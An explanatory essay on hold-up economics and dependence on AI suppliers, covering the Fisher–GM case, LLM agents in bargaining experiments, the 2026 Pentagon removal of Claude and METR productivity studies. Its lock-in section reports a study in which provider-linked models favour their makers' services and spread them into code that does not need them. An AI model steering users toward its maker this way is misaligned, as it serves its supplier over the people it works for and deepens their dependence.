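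Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, replied that the critics had not separated two periods. He agreed that the contract worked well until 1924, and counted 12 of Fisher's 14 new plants near GM's. But GM's output rose 42% in 1925 and another 48% in 1926, while buyers were switching to closed cars. Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in two years. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies in Flint, Michigan, near the Buick assembly plant. Fisher kept making them in Detroit, 57 miles away, and could add 17.6% to the extra shipping and labour costs.

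Nobody disputes that Fisher resisted the move to Flint. Freeland considers this a sensible business decision, since Fisher's largest plant was in Detroit and also supplied Chrysler. Klein concedes that a new plant in Flint, with only four years left on the contract, would have let GM hold up Fisher in 1929. Klein's strongest evidence is the testimony of Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time, who said almost thirty years later that buying the rest of Fisher was "a must". The International Center for Law & Economics' *Klein v. Coase III* reports that economists still disagreed about the facts nearly thirty years after the 1978 article.

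The case is therefore weak evidence that companies merge to escape hold-up, but it shows how quickly a good contract can stop suiting the buyer. GM's arrangement worked for five years, and then GM had to cut production for lack of bodies while Fisher was expanding its plant for Chrysler. The case also shows that a supplier can leave a buyer in trouble just by serving its other customers.

### How hold-up works

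*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a unit to one customer's needs. This raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but the unit is worthless to anyone else. The adaptation adds $12,000 of value for $8,000, so at the right price both sides would gain from it.

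Before spending $8,000 to adapt a unit, the supplier would want at least that much for it. Once it has spent the money, it cannot get it back by refusing to sell. If the customer now offers $1,000, the supplier loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A supplier that expects this won't adapt the unit, and the $4,000 net gain is lost.

In the setter model, the customer is the proposer and the supplier is the approver. Once the supplier has paid for the adaptation, the lowest price it will accept falls from $8,000 to almost nothing. Unlike Oregon's voters, the supplier weakened its own position by investing.

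The money at risk is part of what economists call a quasi-rent, the amount an asset earns beyond what it could earn in its next best use. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a printing press. A newspaper publisher pays the press's owner $5,500 a day for printing. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the owner could move it elsewhere and earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore $3,000 a day.

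How much of this the publisher can take depends on who else wants the press. If nobody else nearby does, the publisher can cut its payment to just over $2,500 and the owner will still leave the press where it is. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 for it on the same site, the first can take only $2,000. The owner can also threaten to remove the press. That threat is credible even if removing it would be illegal, because a newspaper loses a lot of money when it misses a day's printing.

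### Contracts, ownership and a second supplier

A long contract can fix the price before anyone invests, but it cannot cover everything that might happen. GM's contract covered price and exclusivity, but not who should build a plant in Flint when demand tripled. Courts are also slow. The American company Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium almost three years before Klein and colleagues wrote their paper. The lawsuits were still undecided when they wrote it, and customers that had settled got much less than the contracts had promised.

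Most companies also rely on reputation, because a supplier that cheats one customer may lose future business. Klein argues that this works only within a certain range. Suppose exploiting a customer would cost a supplier $10 million in future business. The supplier will behave if it could gain $6 million by cheating, but perhaps not if demand triples and it could gain $18 million. Reputation also restrains a supplier less when both sides know the relationship is about to end.

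Another remedy is for one company to own both sides. Oliver Williamson pointed out that courts stay out of most disputes between parts of the same firm, so its managers can settle them. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart emphasised that an asset's owner decides how to use it when the contract doesn't specify. Buying an asset therefore encourages the buyer to invest in it, but can discourage the seller from doing so. A company also cannot own what people know, so even if GM bought Fisher's machines, the brothers could still threaten to leave.

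A second supplier limits how much the first can demand, as the second publisher does in the printing example. But someone has to pay to keep that option open. Klein and colleagues expected firms that fear hold-up to keep standby facilities they would not otherwise need, and to avoid equipment that suits only one partner. A second supplier is also useful in an emergency only if it can take over the work quickly, which is harder if the customer has adapted everything to the first.

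### Language models play the hold-up game

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported how AI agents handled the choice in their $8,000 example. The agents ran on two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller agent decided whether to adapt a unit, and a buyer agent then responded under one of five kinds of contract. The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios and ran each under every contract with three pairings of models, for a total of 1,440 games. They compared the results with a 2011 laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, in which people played a game with the same structure.

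| Contract | What the buyer can do after the seller decides | Pairs investing: people | Pairs investing: AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Offer any price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Offer any price, knowing that $15,000 is common | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Nothing, since the sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

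The option works because the buyer will pay $15,000 for a unit worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000, so the seller has to adapt the unit to get the sale, and makes $7,000. If the buyer may decline the option and then make a new offer, it can go back to offering $1,000. The agents never invested under that weaker contract, but people did in two-thirds of pairs, perhaps because both sides treated $15,000 as the fair price.

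No seller adapted under the weaker contract, so the researchers separately asked buyer agents what they would offer for a unit the seller had already adapted. The buyers offered at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit changed no investment decision.

The agents might have remembered the textbook answer, so Yao and colleagues also changed the numbers. In some games, the option price was so low that the buyer would buy the unit even without the adaptation. Adapting it would then only cost the seller money. None of the 48 sellers in those games did so, so the agents were evidently responding to the payoffs. However, the players in each game were strangers who would never meet again, and repeated dealings might have made the buyers more generous.

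These results matter for firms that let AI agents negotiate for them. When people trade, some invest on trust, and some contracts work better than theory predicts. The agents in this experiment did not give their partners that leeway. The strict option protected sellers, but only because neither side could reopen talks. In practice, if a buyer declines an option, both sides may still gain from a sale at a lower price, so they may later want to break a promise never to renegotiate.

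### Adapting an organisation to one AI planner

An organisation that adopts an AI planner is usually the side that invests. It reformats its data, rewrites its procedures and trains its staff, and the supplier then sets the renewal price. Yao and colleagues also tested a version of this, in which an AI buyer could invest before dealing with an automated seller. The two main models invested nothing when the seller set the price, but always chose the most profitable level of investment when the buyer set it.

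Suppose an AI planner costs $100,000 a year and an equally good rival charges the same. Switching would cost $40,000 for converting data and procedures and $20,000 for retraining staff, or $60,000 in total. If the organisation looks three years ahead, the current supplier can charge almost $20,000 a year more than the rival before switching saves money. If there is no rival and the organisation has let its planning staff go, the supplier can charge far more.

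Organisations in this position have one advantage over the seller in the $8,000 example, because their investment mostly raises the planner's value to them. Yao and colleagues note that, in theory, options can protect this kind of investor even if the parties may renegotiate. For example, a customer with the right to renew at $100,000 can use it if the supplier asks for more.

But such a contract does little to protect the quality of the plans. The supplier could replace the model with a cheaper one, or with one that favours the supplier's other products. The customer would find this hard to prove, and Klein and colleagues warned that for some assets it may be impossible to specify every aspect of quality in a contract. A customer that would tolerate $20,000 of extra charges would also tolerate plans worth $20,000 less to it.

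Some models already favour their makers' products. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models programming tasks that could use services from several companies. Ten each had ties to one of those companies, and six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the three independent models did. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points when models wrote single pieces of code, and 39.2 points when they worked as agents on whole projects.

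When an agent picked its own company's service for the first file, that company's services also appeared in up to 90.3% of later files that didn't technically need them. Some of this may reflect a general preference for the company rather than an effect of the first choice. Either way, a manager who approves the code makes it harder to switch suppliers. This could happen without anyone at the supplier intending it, because the model's training data may contain more examples of its maker's services.

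Dependence can also make customers check less carefully. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a supplier that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the system. In the model, a customer that cannot easily leave has less use for evidence of a problem, so it monitors less, and the supplier then spends less on prevention.

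In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. It is 37% when switching is very costly. When switching is easier, the customer monitors about three times as much and the chance of harm is 27%. Adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism seems plausible, because few managers will spend a week looking for faults in plans they will have to accept anyway.

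### Why buyers become dependent anyway

Hold-up theory predicts that buyers who expect a supplier to exploit them will invest too little in the relationship, which seems to be the opposite of the fear that organisations will depend too much on AI suppliers.

An organisation can become dependent on an AI system without spending much to adapt it. Letting its planners go or no longer practising its manual process saves money, but can leave it with no other way to do the work. A buyer worried about hold-up should spend more on its fallback, but that spending is easy to cut because it produces nothing in a normal year. Skills can also fade without anyone deciding to give them up, as may be happening to software developers who no longer want to work without AI.

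Short horizons are another explanation. Suppose a planner saves an organisation $50,000 a year for two years, then costs it $30,000 a year more than the old method for five years because the supplier has raised its price. The organisation loses $50,000 overall, but a manager who leaves after two years sees only the $100,000 saving. Suppliers have a reason to price this way. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier work showing that firms whose customers face switching costs tend to "invest then harvest", winning customers first and profiting from them later. A buyer who foresees the later charges may still accept if the early discount is large enough to cover them, so dependence is not always a mistake.

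Competition can push even a far-sighted firm into dependence. Suppose two rivals each earn 20. A firm that adopts an AI planner alone takes 6 from its rival but later loses 4 to the supplier, so it earns 22 and the rival earns 14. If both adopt it, neither takes business from the other, but each still loses 4 to the supplier and earns 16. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by adopting the AI planner, even though both would earn 20 if they agreed to keep their own planners.

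Dependence on AI may also harm people who had no say in it. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that firms can profit from using AI output they cannot check, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. For example, if a hospital can no longer plan its rotas without AI, an outage will harm patients as well as the hospital. A hospital that counts only its own losses will spend too little on a backup.

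These explanations lead to different predictions. If short horizons matter most, firms run by long-term owners should keep stronger fallbacks than firms whose managers change jobs every few years. If competition matters most, public bodies and monopolies should be less dependent than firms with close rivals. If the main problem is harm to others, dependence should fall when organisations have to compensate the people they harm. The papers by Catalini and colleagues and by Burnat and Davidson both present theoretical models, so neither settles which effect is largest.

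The 2011 experiment suggests that none of the three is necessary. Each pair played once, with no rivals and no third party to bear the costs, yet 41.5% invested without a contract. Some people evidently trust their partners or do not think far enough ahead.

### Whether AI makes it easier to leave

AI may also reduce dependence by making it cheaper to switch suppliers. Coding agents can convert data, rewrite software and build replacements for products that companies used to buy. In the earlier example, if an agent cut the cost of converting data and procedures from $40,000 to $5,000, switching would cost $25,000 instead of $60,000, and the amount the supplier could overcharge would fall by more than half.

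In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) finds this argument strongest for simple tools and for custom software that sets a company apart. A company that builds its own software owns the code and can take it elsewhere. It still depends on whoever supplies the AI that writes and maintains that code, but Klotz considers this less binding because several suppliers offer similar models. Companies can also run open models on their own machines, though these usually perform somewhat worse.

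Klotz cites the common estimate that 60–80% of a software system's lifetime cost goes on running, maintaining and eventually retiring it, rather than building it. Suppliers can also use AI to tie their products more closely to each customer's work. Klotz concludes that AI shifts the balance moderately towards building in-house, but much less for systems that are heavily regulated or critical to the business.

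Standard connections between AI systems and other software help customers less than they might expect. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) study specialist software firms whose customers increasingly reach them through a general AI agent. Open standards let these firms connect to many agents, but the company behind a popular agent can still decide which tools the agent uses first, or build its own versions of them. As they write, "The interface is portable; the economic position may not be." They advise firms not to depend on a single agent.

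The same paper describes a burden that remains even when coding is cheap. When a company moves its business rules into prompts and instructions for an agent, somebody has to keep track of them and check that they still work. Hydari and Muzaffar call this rule debt. A new planner might read all the old instructions in an afternoon, but if nobody at the company remembers the reasons for them, nobody can tell whether the new plans are right.

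AI therefore seems likely to make it easier to leave a particular piece of software, but not necessarily the AI supplier behind it. If an organisation has kept its own data, clear records of its rules and staff who can judge a plan, a coding agent could make switching quite cheap. If the supplier holds all of these instead, the organisation may have to ask the supplier's own AI to plan the switch. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is an example of a large customer trying to leave an AI supplier.

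## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the US Department of Defense's classified networks. The department decided to remove Claude at the end of February and had reportedly done so by early October. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued, and a court described the two sides' private negotiations in detail.

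### How Claude came to be the only model

Anthropic reached classified networks in late 2024 through two companies the military already used, the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that no other leading AI model had run there before. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, from March 2025. The order also states that Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

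OpenAI, Google and xAI also supplied the Pentagon with models, but only for unclassified work. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, Claude was still the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems in February 2026.

The Pentagon mostly used Claude to summarise and search information. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent and that it had no connection to weapons, according to *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in Scientific American. Claude also ran inside Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and Pentagon programmers used it to write a lot of software.

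### The terms in dispute

Anthropic's terms for the military had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar language in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

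Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon can already collect data such as social media posts and concealed-carry permits, and AI could extract far more information from them. If much of this is legal, a promise to follow the law would not prevent it.

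The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and elected leaders should set the limits on the military, and that a supplier should not add its own. Officials also said the two exceptions had too many grey areas to work with. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably find that intolerable mid-operation. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. District Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

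AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is close to a complaint of hold-up, but Anthropic's two limits were already in force when the Pentagon adopted Claude, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, later asked for new terms. AFPI's argument works better as a warning that a limit that doesn't affect a customer at signing can become a serious constraint two years later, once the customer wants to do more with the product. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in February that neither limit affected current operations.

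### The ultimatum

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it exclude a supplier on security grounds. The designation took several steps, so news reports give different dates for it, from late February to 5 March.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
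| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | At 3:47 p.m. President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announces the designation and a phase-out of up to six months |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 5 March | The Pentagon makes the notice public, and its chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days |

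The last date is slightly uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later appeals court opinion, dates the removal order to 6 March. The district court cites the memo itself and dates it to 5 March, which would make the deadline 1 September.

On 24 February, Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared the company a threat.

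### Who was proposing to whom

The dispute was over the terms on which Claude would keep working for the Pentagon, and each side refused the other's terms. Nobody was refusing a plan that Claude had drafted, and officers could still reject anything it produced.

From early December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language, which is ordinary bargaining. The meeting on 24 February was much closer to the setter model, with the Pentagon as proposer and Anthropic as approver. Hegseth put forward one term, which Anthropic could accept or reject by Friday.

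Unlike the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, Hegseth could worsen the consequences of a rejection. Cancelling the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, out of annual revenue that Axios put at $14 billion. With the designation and the wider ban, the company expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, which barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

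Anthropic refused anyway. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". An approver who cares that much about a term may reject it whatever the financial consequences. Refusing also brought Anthropic some customers, though the company could hardly have counted on that. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March.

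The Pentagon was also an approver, and it could either accept Claude with two restrictions or do without it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, but a senior official admitted to Axios that those suppliers' models "are just behind" for specialised government work, and another official expected the separation to be very painful. A company with such a weak fallback might well have accepted the restrictions.

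But the government could also improve its own fallback. Trump told Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was not. The threat may have changed little, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Still, an ordinary customer cannot order a supplier to keep serving it for six months after the relationship ends, or threaten to drive away the supplier's other customers.

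### What the refusal cost

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but Scientific American found that changing everything people have built around it is slow. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic tools then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

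In March, Air Force Times published interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, most of whom disliked the order. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because its prompts and workflows came from Anthropic's coding tool. New systems need security certification before they can run on military networks. One contractor thought this would take months, and the head of a security company said that replacing an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

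Some users stalled because they were still building automated workflows on Claude and did not want to stop. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the six months were up. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

This sort of delay can undo a refusal. The secretary of defense can announce a refusal in an afternoon, but thousands of people have to carry it out, and each person who waits for a settlement increases the organisation's need for one. Staff seem to have complied here because they feared punishment. One official said they were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Few hospital managers could use that kind of fear to get rid of a rota system.

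People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. Changing suppliers could therefore make people temporarily worse at judging AI output, and a count of migrated systems would not show this.

Lockheed Martin, which also had to stop using Claude for military work, said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier for any part of its work. A company would naturally say this to reassure its customers. But if this is true, Lockheed had already done the work of securing alternatives, which the Pentagon now had to do in a hurry.

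### How far the removal succeeded

By June the Pentagon was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the move was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

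The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline. Nine days later, about 90% of the work was done, according to Michael, who had every reason to present the move as a success. That was still much faster than the 12 to 18 months some had predicted, and even a somewhat lower figure would be impressive for a department where, Kahn said, installing Microsoft Office takes months.

BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but sources told the BBC that Claude was still in the system in late September. Both could be partly right, because different parts of the military moved at different times. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reported that a Marine Corps colonel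 had already said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Michael may also have exaggerated.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon got the terms it wanted. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post on 27 February. After protests from the public and its own staff, it amended the deal to add protections against domestic surveillance. Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", in a note he later apologised for. If he was right, the Pentagon got its terms; otherwise, it spent seven months replacing Claude and accepted some of the same limits from OpenAI.

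### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

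In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the 2018 law he relied on does not require a bad motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

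The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same facts about dependence. Judge Lin stressed that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. She therefore saw no more danger in Claude than in any other model. When Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote switch, the majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. The majority's point fits the theory of fallbacks rather well. A customer can refuse an update and keep the old model, but that fallback loses value quickly when rivals and adversaries are improving every few months.

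Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, worried that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in October when they urged the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power". The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably rehear the case.

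The litigation concerned the penalties the Pentagon added, not its freedom to change suppliers. Judge Lin expressly let it move to other AI companies in her first order, and she repeated in her August ruling that it could choose any supplier.

### Changing suppliers and doing without AI

Michael said in September that, apart from the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He mainly worried that troops would have been stuck with an inferior tool if that supplier had fallen behind its rivals. His remedy was to have several models, since the best one may change every month.

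This is sensible, and it also protects against a supplier that makes unwelcome demands. But the Pentagon already had contacts with four companies in February. It lacked a second model that had security clearance, ran on the classified networks, and was familiar to staff. An alternative that needs months of certification is little help to someone with a three-day deadline. Keeping several models ready means paying repeatedly for certification and training, and perhaps building workflows twice, for systems that may get little use in a normal year.

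Having several suppliers also helps only where their products can replace one another. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began to deploy it around then, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude. Officials also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos at the White House. The government was evidently firmer in refusing Anthropic's models for work that ChatGPT or Grok could do.

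The Pentagon seems never to have considered doing this work without AI. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth promised a seamless transition to another service, and by mid-March Stanley was looking for several language models. Some people went back to Excel while they waited for the next model, but nobody presented this as a plan.

An office that refuses one AI supplier can switch to another, while an office that refuses AI altogether has to rely on its own staff. Suppose Claude's work is worth 100 to an office, the best rival's is worth 90, and the staff's own is worth 40. The office loses 10 by leaving Claude, once the switch is complete, so Anthropic cannot demand much more than that. It loses 60 by giving up AI. Now suppose every model has the same flaw, which takes 30 off the value of its work. Claude's work is then worth 70 and the rival's 60, so the office will still prefer either of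 them to its own staff's. Having several suppliers protects a customer from the faults and demands of any one of them, but not from those they all share.

The four AI companies could plausibly have made the same demands of the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had sought protections like Anthropic's, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon could have accepted them, tried to compel a supplier, built its own model or gone without. Going without would have been far harder than removing Claude was in 2026.

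Going without AI is likely to get harder. The staff who went back to Excel in March could do so because they still remembered how. At the conference where Michael spoke in September, another official described a new rule that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The official wanted people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, and staff can still do the work unaided first, but the rule gives them no reason to.

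## Software developers who no longer want to work without AI

A research group offered to pay software developers for their work if they would do about half of it without AI, and a growing share declined. The developers had a choice, unlike some Pentagon staff, who had to go back to searching data by hand when the Pentagon removed Claude.

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers who were working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmer Simon Willison reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had thought AI was speeding them up.

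*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt, starting in August 2025, to repeat the exercise with newer tools. The 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first experiment, had a median of ten years' experience. They listed the tasks they meant to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each took. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

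| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone are compatible with AI making no difference. But METR doesn't trust them. It thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that the experiment missed much of the gain because of who took part and which tasks they brought.

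### The tasks developers kept back

More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join its study, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

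A few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the developer leaves the two 20-hour tasks out of the experiment, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 76, a saving of 5%.

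Some developers may have stayed away, or held back tedious tasks, because METR cut the pay from $150 an hour in the first experiment to $50 in the second. From its interviews and surveys, METR (2026) concludes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that the pay cut probably contributed. That seems right, but METR did not offer different developers different rates, so nobody knows how many refusals the original rate would have prevented.

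METR paid developers by the hour, so working without AI didn't lower their hourly pay, even if a job took 20 hours instead of 2. But it slowed progress on their own projects and apparently left them quite frustrated.

### METR's later measurements

METR has since tried several ways around the problem, most of which don't require people to work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes one of the ways that takes the least effort. A researcher collected 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially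 lower.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

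In the survey, the median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month. METR calls this weak evidence, with good reason. It had Claude estimate the salaries, some respondents named sums larger than their estimated wage, and an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of gains that go mostly to the employer. METR suggests a better version that would actually take AI away from some respondents for a month.

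METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a pilot in which all participants used AI. They had eight hours to make a program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

That is a useful measure of how much better one model is than another. But a company with only this kind of figure would know what it loses by changing models and not what it loses by giving up AI, which at the Pentagon looked like a much larger loss. METR notes that experiments with an unaided group may become more expensive as unaided work takes more extra effort. So organisations will find it hardest to learn how much worse they would do without AI when they depend on it most.

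### Better tools or weaker skills

Some experienced developers refused paid work without AI in METR's second experiment on developer productivity. In a blog post on the experiment, *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) interprets the refusals as a sign that developers now rely on AI too heavily to work without it. METR attributes them mainly to better tools. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it measures only the gap between work done with and without AI, which widens whether tools improve or developers become more reliant on them.

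Comparing the unaided work that the ten returning developers did in the two experiments could hide a real loss of skill, because they chose their own tasks each time. If they withheld tasks they dreaded doing by hand from the second experiment, their later unaided tasks were easier than the earlier ones.

The timing favours METR's reading. The people in its 2026 survey had been programming for 12 years on average and using coding agents for seven months. Most of them are unlikely to have forgotten how to program in that time, whereas the tools had plainly become much better. Another possible explanation is that people enjoy using AI, which is the reason one developer gave for hesitating to come back for the second experiment.

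*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) suggests that enjoying AI could become a form of dependence. It predicts an end state called preference inversion, in which people who can no longer manage without AI feel that they simply prefer to use it. If so, asking developers why they want AI won't reveal whether they still have a choice, and somebody has to watch them work without it to find out.

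Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Budzyń and others measured the adenoma detection rate of colonoscopy specialists at several medical centres. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can turn into cancer. After the doctors had routinely used AI to help spot these growths for several months, their detection rate in examinations without AI was significantly lower than before.

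This study is more relevant than anything METR has measured because it compares unaided work before and after people got used to AI. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. Once a clinic has an AI system, the patients it examines without the system may differ from those it examined before, and a busier clinic might find fewer growths for reasons unrelated to skill. Margondai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model continued to do worse when they later wrote unaided, and a three-year study linking reliance on GPS to poorer spatial memory. They call the whole body of evidence "convergent rather than conclusive".

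The closest evidence on programming concerns beginners. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Balepur and others in which students with coding agents did better at first on their immediate tasks but understood the code less well.

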